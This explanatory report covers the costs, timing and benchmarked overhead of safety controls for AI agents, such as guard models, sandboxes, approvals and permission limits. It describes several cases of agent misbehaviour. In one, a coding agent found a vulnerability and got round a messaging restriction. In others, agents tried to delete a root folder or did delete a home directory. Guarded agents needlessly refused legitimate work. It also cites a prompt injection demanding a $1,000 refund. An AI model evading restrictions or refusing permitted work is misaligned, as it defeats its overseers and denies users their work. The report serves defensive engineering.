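# Adding Safety Controls to AI Agents After the Capabilities Are Built: Costs, Speed and the Comparison with Robotics

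## AI agents, safety controls and what adding them late means

An AI agent is a language model that chooses an action, carries it out through a software tool, reads the result and then chooses the next action. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and move information between business systems. Many teams get the agent working first and then add safety controls, which are the permission limits, checks, approvals and stop buttons that keep it from doing damage. Robot builders, at least in principle, design the protective stop before the machine runs near anyone. Whether adding controls late is a costly mistake or a sensible way to learn what needs controlling depends a good deal on which control a team adds and what "late" means.

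### How the loop works

The model at the centre of an agent produces only text. A surrounding program, often called the harness, sends it the instructions, the user's request and a list of available tools. When the model's reply names a tool and supplies its inputs, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends everything back for another turn. Each such action is a tool call. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool or calls one reserved for final answers. An error or a limit on the number of turns can also end it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which the model works only within a path fixed by ordinary code.

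Memory is the conversation so far, and sometimes notes from earlier sessions, which the harness keeps and shows the model again. Permissions determine which tools the model can call and what those tools can access. For example, an agent may be able to read a database but not write to it. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists controls and logging among an agent's core components. IMDA added them only in version 1.5, after more than 60 companies gave feedback on the original.

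*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) sets out a scale of how much people still decide under different agent designs. With a multi-step agent, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which of them to use, when and how. At the top of the scale, the system writes and runs new code, so people no longer decide which functions exist. Most commercial agents that handle customers' requests through a fixed set of tools are multi-step agents, so their owners can still keep an agent from calling a function by not providing it.

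### Why an action is a different problem from a wrong answer

In 2024 a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a fare policy that its chatbot had invented. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), the chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket after his grandmother's death and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars. The error caused harm because Moffatt believed it and bought a ticket, not because the chatbot changed anything in the airline's systems.

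Delta's assistant had more power, because in 2026 Delta extended it from answering questions to cancelling trips. According to one passenger's account in View from the Wing's *Delta's AI Told A Passenger Her Flight Home Was Safe* (2026), she asked it to cancel her outbound flight and keep the return. The assistant replied that the return remained booked, but her refund record listed both flights, and Delta's staff reportedly told her they could not restore the trip. The blog suggests that the system may have cancelled the whole ticket while the chat layer described the change she had asked for. If so, the error was in the tool call, and a filter on the assistant's text would not have caught it because the reply was polite, relevant and matched her request.

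People can usually question a chatbot's answer before anything happens, but an agent may act before anyone can object, and some actions are hard to undo. IMDA contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, which can be rescheduled after an error, with one that sends emails to outsiders. One error can also lead to others, as when an agent invents a stock level and then orders too much. IMDA also separates erroneous actions from unauthorised ones, a distinction that hardly arises for a chatbot. For example, a refund can be correct and still exceed what the agent was authorised to pay. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) describes the resulting safety problem as operational rather than purely linguistic, with leaked data, overwritten files and unwanted effects on outside systems replacing harmful text.

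### The kinds of control

A safety control is any mechanism that limits, checks, records or stops what an agent does. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) reserves "control" for constraints from outside the model and uses "alignment" for training that makes the model inclined to behave safely. A wider definition that covers both suits a question about timing, because developers can add either one early or late.

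Permission limits fix what the agent can reach before the loop starts, and the tools enforce them at every call. For example, a user might let an assistant read a calendar but not edit it. *ADEPTS*, a framework from Meta (D'Oro, Drooff and colleagues, 2025), distinguishes permissions that the user grants from constraints that the designer enforces, for instance by choosing which actions are possible. A user can change a permission in a settings menu, but changing the set of possible actions requires changing the tools.

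A sandbox limits the damage a tool can do while it is running. A coding agent might test its program inside an isolated environment that holds a copy of the files and has no network connection, so that a bad command ruins only the copy. The sandbox does not check whether the command is safe. *AgentTrust* (2026), which describes a system for intercepting tool calls, notes that isolation in general constrains where actions execute, and that a separate check can be added.

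Several other controls act between the model's proposal and its execution. A rule-based check is a fixed test written in ordinary code. In *The Guardians*, the engineer slavadubrov gives an example from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A company's IT department can install a rule that forbids the command for deleting a folder and everything in it, and individual projects' settings cannot override it. A guard model is a second model that reads what the agent proposes to do and decides whether to allow it. One version in *MetaPermit* (2026) receives the user's task and the agent's tool calls, and checks whether the calls depart from what the user intended or leak private information. It must answer in a single line, PERMIT or DENY.

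Guard models and rules can also check the user's message before the main model starts, or the final reply before it leaves the system. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* explains that, in the company's software kit for building agents, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that produces the final reply. A payment made in the middle of the chain could therefore go unchecked, so OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect. Developers can also save time by running an input check in parallel with the main agent, but the agent may then start work before the check rejects the input.

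An approval prompt lets a person decide at the same point. In OpenAI's kit, the program records an interruption instead of running the tool, saves the state of the run, and resumes from that state once somebody has approved or rejected the action. The standard example is a request to cancel an order. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes a variant where the user reviews the whole plan once, because people tend to stop paying attention to repeated prompts.

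Logging records every step without blocking any of them. A useful log entry might give the time of a tool call, its arguments and its result. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defences against them, adds that agents must not be able to modify the logs. A stop mechanism, such as a cancel button, a time limit or a cap on the number of turns, applies to the whole loop. It works only if no blocked action goes through while a run is paused or cancelled, and *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports failures of this condition across independently designed agent frameworks.

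Safety training influences which action a model chooses, before there is a proposed action to check. Anthropic, for example, trains its model Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces pausing rather than assuming. A written instruction such as "never refund more than the purchase price" also influences the model's choice and is far easier to add, but IMDA warns that an agent may bypass or "forget" it, and recommends enforcing the limit in the system where possible.

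### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop builds an agent to handle refund requests. Each case takes 20 tool calls. Eighteen look up the order, check the delivery record, open the customer's photographs, consult the returns policy, write messages and update the case file. The other two move money, one by sending a refund to the customer's card and the other by issuing store credit as compensation. Misuse of these two calls is a realistic worry. OpenAI illustrates layered checks with a malicious message that tells a customer-service agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000.

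Suppose also that the shop built its prototype the quick way. The agent uses a support manager's login, its single payment tool can send any amount to any destination, and the model receives the full customer record, including card details. The prototype works well, and the shop now wants to add safety controls.

| Control | In the refund agent | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | A record of all 20 calls, kept out of the agent's reach | Nothing in the agent |
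| Rule-based check | Reject any refund larger than the order total | Nothing, provided the call identifies the order |
| Guard model | Compare each proposed payment with the complaint | Nothing, beyond passing it the case |
| Approval prompt | An employee confirms large refunds | Little, if the run can pause and resume |
| Stop mechanism | A cap on calls per case and a switch to halt all cases | Little for the cap; a clean halt in mid-payment may need new payment tools |
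| Sandbox | Open customers' attachments in isolation | The route that attachments take |
| Permission limits | Refund only orders in open cases, only to the original card | Accounts and tools |
| Trained-in safety | Ask when a claim is ambiguous | The model itself |

The controls in the first few rows are close to true wrappers. In OpenAI's kit, a developer marks a tool as needing approval with one setting in its definition, though the shop still has to find somebody to answer the approval prompts. The sandbox can contain a dangerous attachment, but it doesn't help with refunds, which have to take effect outside it.

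Permission limits require deeper changes. The agent needs its own identity instead of the manager's login, and IMDA recommends tying that identity to an accountable person or department and giving it no more authority than the person it acts for. IMDA concedes that current authorisation systems usually have fixed scopes, which are poorly suited to rights that should change from case to case. The agent also needs a replacement payment tool that has no destination field and can only refund the card used to pay.

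Data flow is probably the hardest to change afterwards, because every later step may rely on the data the model can see. Terminal 3, a company in IMDA's case studies, keeps salaries and bank details inside protected hardware and gives its payroll agent only reference codes. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) proposes a similar separation for actions. The model outputs an intended action, and a separate layer checks it against the actual state of the system before anything executes. In the shop, the model would propose "refund this order, item damaged", and ordinary code would look up the price and the card. This design is better, but the resulting agent differs somewhat from the one the shop tested.

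### What counts as late

A control can be late relative to the model, the product or the release. The shop's cap on refunds is late relative to the model, which its developer finished training months earlier, even if the shop writes the cap on the project's first day. Replacing the manager's login once the prototype works is late relative to the product but not the release, because no customer has used the agent yet. Adding an approval prompt after a month of live refunds is late relative to the release, which matters most to customers. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, launched with limited security controls, and IMDA later published advice on tightening its permissive default settings. Controls can also be late without anyone having postponed them, because the agent gains new capabilities. Checks that suited Delta's assistant when it answered questions were not necessarily enough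 once it could cancel tickets.

A retrofit adds a control to an agent that already works without it, while ordinary iteration adjusts or extends a control that has a place in the design. Much of what OpenAI advises is iteration: teams start with the risks they know about and add guardrails as failures appear. If the shop's payment calls already pass through a checkpoint, adding a rule about gift cards is a small edit. Building the first checkpoint after the agent works is a retrofit, even if the code is just as short.

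A control that a team designs early and switches on later belongs in neither group. The shop might build the approval prompt at the start, leave it off while testing with fake payments, and turn it on at launch. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy has approval settings that each team can loosen for a harmless prototype and tighten for a project that touches live systems. From outside, switching on an existing control in month six can look the same as writing a new one. The difference is whether the accounts, the saved state and the people to answer approval requests were there all along. Toolkits make the distinction harder to draw, since a shop that adds approvals late may be using a pause that the toolkit's designers planned from the beginning.

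These choices lead to four kinds of cost. Building cost is the work of designing, writing and testing a control, which may or may not grow as the team waits. Running cost is the time, money and lost work that the control adds to each refund case, including when it blocks or delays harmless refunds. Delay cost is what the shop loses, in wages or customers, because the agent goes live later. Harm before the control exists is the money wrongly paid, data leaked and customers wronged while the agent runs without it.

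## Why development teams build the capability first

The shop in the refund example got its agent working before it turned to controls. Developers describe much the same order in their own projects. Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, interviewed 20 people from 12 organisations who build coding agents, then surveyed 80 builders. One interviewee said that "we run with our eyes closed" for efficiency, despite knowing the danger, and fix problems as they come up.

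Teams build the capability first partly because companies compete, but a team with no rivals would still have reasons to work in this order. Some of these reasons explain why teams delay safety controls but don't justify the delay. Others justify waiting until a prototype runs, though rarely until customers are using the agent.

### Hazards that appear only when the agent runs

An agent chooses its tools anew in each case, so it might do many things that nobody has listed. Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers for *The Perils of Agency* (2026). The developers came from different product teams, and all had already worked on the risks of an agent product. IBM's cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine. Ten of the developers struggled to assess risks. One, who worked on a legal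 and compliance agent, saw almost no way to label an output correct or incorrect. Another could not get enough realistic test cases from a client.

Running an agent reveals problems that a planning meeting would miss. One of the coding-agent builders described a production system that restricted broadcasting messages. The agent spent nearly an hour writing scripts, found a vulnerability and got round the restriction. A team could have listed unauthorized messages as a hazard on the first day, but it could hardly have predicted how the agent would manage to send them.

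Developers can often tell from an agent's tools what kind of harm it could cause. An agent that can send money, for example, can send it to the wrong person. It is much harder to foresee which actions will lead to that harm. This matters more for a control like a guard model, which needs a description of suspicious behaviour, than for one like a payment tool that can only refund the original card.

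A team also doesn't need live customers to learn how its agent behaves. The shop could replay last year's refund cases with a fake payment tool. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) covers 20 case studies of agents in production or pilot use and survey answers on 86 such systems. The teams interviewed said they released agents to their own employees first, because errors there have milder consequences and people can step in more easily. So the difficulty of listing hazards is a fair reason to add some controls after the prototype, but a poor reason to leave them until after the release.

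### Tools that keep changing

A safety control depends on the design of the tool it restricts. The shop's cap on refunds reads the amount in the payment call, so if the team later splits that tool in two or renames the field, somebody has to rewrite the cap, or it may stop working without anyone noticing. Nine of the IBM developers mentioned putting off risk work under time pressure, especially when products or models changed faster than the team could evaluate and fit new safeguards.

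Teams that wait for an agent's tools to stop changing before they add safety controls may wait indefinitely. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects, each with at least 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity) on the code-sharing site GitHub. In 127 of them, plugins or similar extensions could add new tools for the model to call, and 152 gave the agent several ways to take similar actions. Google's coding agent Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a command line, the file system, a browser and outside extensions, so an approval prompt on one of these may not cover the others.

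Dai and colleagues found approval or authorisation mechanisms in 142 of those 152 projects, sandboxing or other isolation in 106 and permission rules in 101. But projects did not always apply these controls consistently across equivalent routes. The counts show that the mechanisms exist in the code, but not whether they work.

An agent's tools keep changing, which is a decent reason to delay rules about particular tools. It is also a reason to build the checkpoint early, because a single place that every call must pass through does not depend on which tools exist. A team that adds the checkpoint later has to find every route to the file system that the agent has gained in the meantime.

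### Starting from a general model

Most teams that deploy agents never build the underlying capability. In 14 of Pan and colleagues' 20 case studies, the team used an off-the-shelf model with no further training. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. The coding-agent builders usually began with an existing model and written instructions, and moved to more expensive adaptation only if that failed.

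A team that buys a model has one that can write code and plan a sequence of actions before the team has made any design decisions. Every control the team adds therefore comes after the model, but it need not come after the rest of the design. For example, the model cannot issue refunds for a shop until the shop connects it to a payment tool, and the shop chooses which login the agent uses.

A team that buys a model may also assume that the vendor has already done the safety work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models working as chatbots. The vendor's training therefore covers less than the team might expect, and the vendor does not know what the team will connect to the model.

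Staufer and colleagues describe this problem in HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses set up their own agents. HubSpot cannot anticipate every use, its customers cannot inspect the model, and much of the responsibility for guardrails falls to them. A small firm that fills in a template may not realise it has this responsibility.

### Demonstrations, benchmarks and finished tasks

A demonstration persuades people when the agent finishes the task, but a working safety control usually leaves nothing to show because it prevents an error, such as a refund to the wrong card. One of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees said that product managers now build a demo first because it costs so little, and that they may not start with a requirements document. The team might have used that document to record a rule such as "refund only the original card".

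Robotics start-ups face a similar temptation. Andrew Singletary writes in *The Case for a Safety-First Foundation in Embodied AI* (Electronic Design, 2025) that early-stage companies often concentrate on showing capabilities to investors and leave safety for later. Singletary runs 3Laws, which sells safety software for robots, so he has a commercial interest in making this argument, but the incentive he describes is plausible regardless.

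The measures that teams use after the demo also favor putting capability first. Among the practitioners with deployed agents whom Pan and colleagues surveyed, 80% gave higher productivity as a reason for building one and 12% gave risk mitigation. The teams they interviewed commonly measured productivity by the total time a task took. An approval prompt adds to that time whenever it pauses a task, but the measure doesn't include the losses the prompt prevents. Twelve of the IBM developers described a trade-off between reducing risk and agent performance. Twenty-two mentioned the engineering cost of controls, more than mentioned any other barrier. That cost continued after release because somebody had to maintain the controls as new attacks appeared.

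The one good argument for building the capability first is that many agents fail or disappoint, and safety work on a prototype that the team throws away is wasted. A shop that isn't sure whether a model can read a returns policy should probably find out before it designs an approval queue. This argument no longer applies once the shop decides to keep the agent.

Tests can also reward more than finished tasks. Lyu and colleagues found teams that defined their evaluations early, often before building the system, because they could not otherwise tell whether a change had helped. A team that already writes 50 refund cases the agent should complete could add ten that it should refuse. This seems uncommon, as Dai and colleagues rarely found tests of an agent's limits, deliberate attacks or failures that develop over several tool calls.

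### Reviewers who arrive at the end

Fifteen of the 35 IBM developers described taking limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they saw as outside their job. One, who said "I'm the tech guy", left regulatory concerns to the organisation. Another depended on a tool with a known vulnerability, but the team that owned the tool did not consider fixing it a priority.

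When developers divide the work this way, a safety or security reviewer could plausibly first see an agent when it is nearly finished, though these interviews do not measure how often that happens. By then, the people building the agent have already chosen the login, the payment tool and the data the model receives. Asking for an extra approval prompt at that point is reasonable, but asking for new accounts and a different flow of data could delay the product by weeks.

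Late review seems to be more a scheduling habit than a requirement of the work. A reviewer who did not build the agent may notice what its builders missed, and does need something to look at, but could start from a list of the agent's tools and accounts. The team has that list before the agent handles its first case.

### Prototypes that go into service

Nobody at the shop intended the agent to use a manager's login permanently. It was the quickest way to find out whether the idea worked. Once it did, replacing the login looked like extra work with no visible benefit, and a redesign doesn't happen unless someone schedules it.

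AI-written code probably makes this worse. Lyu and colleagues use the term comprehension debt for code that a team accepts before anyone can explain or safely change it. One interviewee described running the code and moving on if it worked, then not knowing how to begin restructuring it later. To replace the manager's login, the shop has to find every part of the program that relies on it, which is much harder if nobody has read the program.

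Teams appear to seldom revise their agents' settings. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) covers 6,145 configuration files for AI agents, 58% of which had never been revised after they were added. Only 31 files declared explicit permission scopes. However, about two-thirds of the files were less than six months old, and the permission count is only indicative. Teams can also set permissions elsewhere.

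However, deployed agents are more restricted than research prototypes, which suggests that many teams do add restrictions before release. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey of 100 peer-reviewed papers on agents for security work, found that 95% of the systems supported fully autonomous operation, while 13% had a guardrail layer and 13% included any human review. In Pan and colleagues' sample of deployed agents, by contrast, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Sixteen of the 20 case studies used workflows that developers had defined in advance. One agent for investigating outages could write bug reports but could not change the live system.

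Pan and colleagues also found higher step counts among research prototypes in their survey, which they interpret as teams exploring autonomy early and then limiting it for deployment. They may well be right, although they compared different systems rather than following the same ones over time. Their participants also volunteered, and a team with a badly controlled agent might be less willing to discuss it. Even among these fairly cautious teams, interviewees put quality and correctness ahead of security, and often got security indirectly from limits they had chosen for reliability.

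### The case for learning before guarding

The best argument for waiting is that a control built on guesses may guard against the wrong thing. Suppose the shop guesses that its main danger is a customer who tricks the agent into an enormous refund. It builds a guard model to spot manipulation and caps refunds at $500. Then it runs the agent on old cases and finds that enormous refunds almost never happen. But the agent fairly often refunds a customer's card and also issues store credit for the same damaged item, with both payments under the cap. The shop has paid for two controls that miss its actual problem, and they may give it false confidence.

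Better models can also make a control obsolete. Builders told Lyu and colleagues that mechanisms designed around an older model's weaknesses could become redundant or even hold back a stronger model, and one called them "shackles". In the survey, 67.9% rated it effective to separate lasting parts of the system from those that only compensate for a current model's flaws. Most of these mechanisms were engineering workarounds, so the finding applies best to controls that correct a model's mistakes. It applies less well to limits on what the agent can reach, which remain useful however capable the model becomes.

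Teams that wait may also get a better control. Thirteen of the IBM developers said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and 17 worried that the available controls were inconsistent, often because the controls themselves relied on language models. A guard model installed in the first week could be unreliable and aimed at the wrong behaviour. OpenAI's advice to begin with known risks and add guardrails as failures appear makes good sense for controls of this sort.

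Some limits, however, require very little knowledge of the hazards. The clearest is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task needs. To apply it, the shop has to know what the refund agent is for. If the agent can only refund orders in open cases, and only to the card used to pay, it cannot send money to a stranger, whether the attempt comes from a malicious message, a model error or something nobody has thought of yet.

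*LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (2025) makes this case for agents in general and adds other established principles, such as checking every access and using several layers of defence. It is a position paper with a conceptual design and reports no measurements. Practitioners seem to agree with it. In Lyu and colleagues' survey, 80.8% of respondents rated it effective to enforce high-risk limits below the level of written instructions, through least privilege, sandboxing, interception of tool calls and explicit human authorisation. The survey asked about these measures as a group, so the figure does not show how effective respondents consider least privilege on its own.

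In one incident from the same interviews, an agent launched several thousand sub-agents, each handling part of a task. The sub-agents ran out of room in their contexts, lost their instructions and deleted the user's home directory. An instruction works only while it remains in the model's context. If the operating system had blocked the sub-agents from deleting anything outside a working folder, they could not have deleted the home directory, even after losing their instructions.

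Least privilege, though, requires the team to know what the task needs, and early in a project it may not. For example, it may not know whether the refund agent needs a customer's full order history or only the order in dispute. A general assistant's needs may never settle, because its task changes with each user request. One IBM developer said that an agent loses value the more its developers limit its tools, and wondered how to give users freedom without letting them hurt themselves. Least privilege also doesn't prevent the double payment, because the agent needs both of the tools involved.

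Still, the two kinds of wrong guess have different consequences. If the shop gives the agent too little access, a call fails during testing and the developer widens the limit. If it gives too much, everything works, so the developer has no prompt to check. This difference favours starting with narrow access wherever the task is reasonably clear. The size of a cap, the wording of a guard model's instructions and the choice of which refunds need approval can wait for evidence from test cases. This reason for waiting doesn't apply to the agent's identity and access, or to logging, since the logs supply much of that evidence.

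### What developers disclose

Developers' public documents are consistent with their putting capability first. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) found that developers generally published plenty about what their agents could do and little about safety and risk management. Staufer and colleagues revised the index to cover fewer agents in more detail, using information public at the end of 2025. They recorded 45 items for each of 30 agents, including eight items on safety, evaluation and social impact. Of the 240 entries for those eight items, 135 were empty.

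Researchers found no internal safety test results for 25 agents and no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a system card (a document on a system's tests and risks) that covered the agent and not just the model inside it. Developers reported scores on capability benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks, for nine agents, but often disclosed no safety evaluations for them.

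The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), shows a similar gap among the underlying models. It compares seven leading models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Almost all their developers published results on shared capability benchmarks. On nine benchmarks for safety and related qualities, most results were missing, and only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two.

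An empty entry is weak evidence about what a company does. Staufer and colleagues write "none found" where they found no public information, and "none" only where they confirmed that nothing exists. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. Stanford HAI similarly notes that developers run internal tests and simulated attacks on their models but rarely publish the results in a comparable form. A company may also prefer not to describe its defences to attackers.

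Evidence from open-source projects suggests that developers may isolate agents much more often than they document. Staufer and colleagues found sandboxing or similar isolation documented for nine of the 30 agents they studied. Dai and colleagues, who could read the code, found it in 107 of the 153 projects where the agent might reach files outside its workspace. The comparison is only suggestive because the samples differ, with coding tools more common in the second. Documentation can also overstate a company's safety, since a documented control may be optional, weak or switched off.

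Disclosures are least informative about when controls were added. An entry that records a sandbox at the end of 2025 does not show whether the developers planned it from the start or added it after an incident. Interviews describe the order of work, but they rely on memory and on people willing to talk, and Lee and colleagues interviewed people from only one company. Version histories would be better evidence because they record when each control entered the code. Dai and colleagues studied 157 public projects but examined each at only one point in its history.

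## What safety controls cost while an agent runs

A safety control adds overhead every time the agent runs, whether the team built it in the first week or a year after release. This overhead consists of extra processing time, model fees, false stops and time spent waiting for people. In tests published in 2026, the added processing time ranged from a fraction of a millisecond per check to more than three minutes per task. A team has considerable control over where its agent falls in that range, mainly through which actions it checks and whether a model or a fixed rule checks them.

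### How the cost grows with each action

If the shop puts a guard model in front of every tool call, the refund agent has to wait for a verdict before each one. At 0.6 seconds a check, 20 checks add 12 seconds to the case. Checking only the two calls that move money adds 1.2 seconds. A customer who expects an answer by email won't notice either delay, but a customer in a live chat may well notice the 12 seconds.

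Fees can grow faster than the number of checks, because a guard often has to read the record of the case so far before it can judge the next step. Model providers charge by the token, a unit of text usually a little shorter than a word. If each call adds 500 tokens to the record, the first check reads 500 tokens, the twentieth reads 10,000, and all 20 read 105,000. If the shop checks only the two payments and they come last, the guard still reads 19,500 tokens. This cuts the number of checks by nine-tenths but the reading by only about four-fifths.

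Each additional check can also block a harmless action. The agent may then try again, which uses more model calls, or pass the case to an employee. An approval prompt delays every action that requires it, so a shop that asks for approval of both payments can make the same customer wait twice.

### The odds of a false stop

Let f be the chance that a control stops a harmless action, and n the number of actions it checks. One harmless action gets through with probability 1 − f. If the control's errors are independent of each other, all n get through with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one false stop is:

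1 − (1 − f)^n

If the guard wrongly stops 1% of harmless calls (f = 1%), checking all 20 calls interrupts about 18% of harmless cases (1 − 0.99^20), or roughly 182 customers in 1,000. Checking only the two calls that move money interrupts about 2%, or roughly 20 in 1,000. To reach 2% while still checking all 20 calls, the shop would need a guard with a tenth of the false-stop rate, about 0.1% per call.

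The independence assumption is doubtful, because a guard that misreads one customer's message may stop several calls in the same case, concentrating the false stops on fewer customers. In the extreme, where the guard stops either every call in a case or none, only 1% of cases are affected, though the average is still 0.2 false stops per case. So 18% is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. The rate may also differ between calls. If the guard is stricter about payments than about look-ups, as one would hope, checking only the payments reduces the share of affected cases by less than a factor of nine.

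Small tests give only a rough estimate of f. *AgentRedBench* (2026) reports that a small guard flagged none of 110 harmless tool responses, but the 95% confidence interval extended to 2.7%. At that rate, 42% of cases with 20 checks would have at least one false stop.

A false stop doesn't always ruin the task, though. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a guard for coding agents that intercepts the requests a running program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file or contacting a server. On harmless tasks, it wrongly denied at least one request in 3.42% of tool calls, but only 0.25% of tool calls failed as a result. By the formula, a task with 20 calls would have a 50% chance of a false stop but only a 5% chance of a failed call. Programs can often continue after a denial. For example, a command that lists files may print the owners' ID numbers if it can't look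 up their names.

### Measurements on coding agents

Joos and Pradel timed their guard, AgentBouncer, on 85 harmless tasks that asked an agent to fix real software bugs. Without the guard, the agent took 60 seconds and cost just under one cent per task. With it, the agent took 108 seconds, an increase of 79%, and cost 38% more. The agent resolved 72.9% of the tasks with the guard and 71.5% without it, a difference too small to mean much.

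They ran several other systems on the same tasks. AgentSentinel, which reviews events just after they happen, made about 64 model calls per task, compared with about eight for AgentBouncer, and added 356% to the time and 364% to the cost. AgentSpec, which uses only hand-written rules, added no time. But its rules blocked 26% of harmless tool calls, largely because one rule forbade running any Python code, and the agent resolved only 63.5% of the tasks.

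The worst result came from having Meta's Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, judge every tool call. It refused 72% of harmless calls, and the agent resolved about 1% of the tasks. The cost of running the agent's model, excluding the guard, roughly doubled, presumably because the agent kept looking for other ways to do the work.

A control can also add little time or expense and still leave a lot of legitimate work undone. In *AgentGuard*, Dai and Wang (2027) gave a coding agent 15 written guardrails, which it loads when they are relevant, but nothing intercepts its actions. Average time per run rose from 93.3 to 97.0 seconds, or 3.9%, and cost rose by 2.5%. But the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of runs, which it never did without the guardrails.

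Each of Dai and Wang's tasks included one step designed to cause trouble, such as an unsafe request or a missing file, so the refusal rate on everyday work could be quite different. With the guardrails, the agent handled that step properly, did nothing improper and finished all the legitimate work in 35.0% of runs, up from 21.7%.

### Measurements on office tasks and robots

The 0.6 seconds in the refund example is close to a measured figure. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small guard model that took 599.9 milliseconds per check on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in areas such as email and banking. The agent made 4.22 checked calls per task on average, so the guard took about 2.5 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time.

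The guard's effect on task completion varied much more across benchmarks than the time it added. The agent completed 89.7% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks without the guard and 90.7% with it. On a second benchmark, AgentDyn, completion fell from 73.3% to 66.7%. On the harmless half of AgentHarm, which pairs harmful requests with similar harmless ones, it fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. A team that tested only on AgentDojo would conclude that the guard added a couple of seconds and did not reduce task completion.

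Some guards try to correct a plan instead of blocking it. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIAD, a guard that can allow an action, refuse it, or return it with written feedback so that the agent revises its plan. TRIAD raised the average time per step from 1.88 to 6.98 seconds, and the slowest step took 27.5 seconds. These times include the agent's extra planning as well as the guard's processing. The delay is about ten seconds on a task with two tool calls, and would approach two minutes on one as long as the refund case if the average held. With TRIAD, four different agents refused between 12.5% and 19.3% of AgentHarm's harmless requests, compared with at most 4% without it.

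More expensive checking can justify its cost by interrupting fewer successful runs. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, which checks separately whether the agent has chosen the right tool, whether the tool's inputs come from the conversation, and whether the user's request could mean something else. This took 3.6 model calls on average and cost $0.011 per case, against $0.003 for a single model asked directly whether the action was right. But ProvenanceGuard intervened in only 13.0% of runs that had ended successfully, compared with 31.2% for the single model.

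If each intervention takes an employee one minute at $24 an hour, ProvenanceGuard would add about 80 cents in fees and save about $7 in wages over 100 successful runs. This estimate is rough because the averages for fees and interventions come from different sets of models, but the savings are much larger than the fees. Some of the interventions may also have been reasonable, because a run can succeed even when the user's request was unclear.

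CaMeL, a 2025 design that separates trusted instructions from untrusted data, causes the largest slowdown relative to the unguarded agent. It turns the user's request into a fixed plan at the start, then runs that plan as restricted code. For a refund, the plan might be to look up the order, check the delivery record and refund the card if the item arrived damaged. A customer's message could then supply details but couldn't add another payment.

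*ToolFence* (2026) compares several defences on 200 AgentDojo tasks. The unprotected agent took 6.31 seconds per task and CaMeL took 81.7, almost 13 times as long, because it called the model repeatedly to write its code. The paper proposes its own rival to CaMeL, also called ToolFence, which took 10.3 seconds. CaMeL's fixed plan also makes it less flexible. Joos and Pradel point out that a coding agent has to change its plan when a test fails, and a refund agent might have to when the delivery record contradicts the customer.

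The time guards take varies just as widely on robots. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, tested six guards on a simulated household robot whose plans came from a language model, using 300 safe tasks. A purely rule-based guard took 0.00 seconds per task. Guards that made a single call to a specially trained model took 0.12 to 0.60 seconds, and those that made several calls took 7.59 to 22.81 seconds.

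A slow, elaborate guard is not necessarily good at telling safe instructions from harmful ones. The slowest guard was the best at preventing harm, but it also stopped 91% of the safe instructions and cut completed tasks from 65% to 11%. With the rule-based guard, the robot completed 64%.

### Why the figures don't form a ranking

| Control and source | Task | Added time | Fees and harmless work |
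|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard (Zheng and colleagues) | Simulated office tasks | 2.5 s per task, 7.24% of total time | Completed tasks 89.7% without, 90.7% with |
| AgentBouncer (Joos and Pradel) | Fixing software bugs | 60 s to 108 s per task (+79%) | Cost +38%; completed tasks 71.5% without, 72.9% with |
| AgentSentinel (Joos and Pradel) | Same | +356% | Cost +364%; completed tasks 76.5% |
| AgentSpec (Joos and Pradel) | Same | −2% | Cost +12%; completed tasks 63.5% |
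| AgentGuard (Dai and Wang) | Coding tasks with one troublesome step | 93.3 s to 97.0 s per run (+3.9%) | Cost +2.5%; needless refusals in 19.3% of runs |
| TRIAD (Sun and colleagues) | Short simulated tasks | 1.88 s to 6.98 s per step | Refusals of harmless requests 12.5–19.3%, from 0–4% |
| ProvenanceGuard (She and colleagues) | Recorded agent runs | 2.9 s or 7.5 s per case, depending on the guard's model | $0.011 per case; interventions in 13.0% of successful runs |
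| ToolFence (*ToolFence*) | Simulated office tasks | 6.31 s to 10.3 s per task | Agent's own token use close to the baseline |
| CaMeL (*ToolFence*) | Same | 6.31 s to 81.7 s per task | Repeated model calls to write code |
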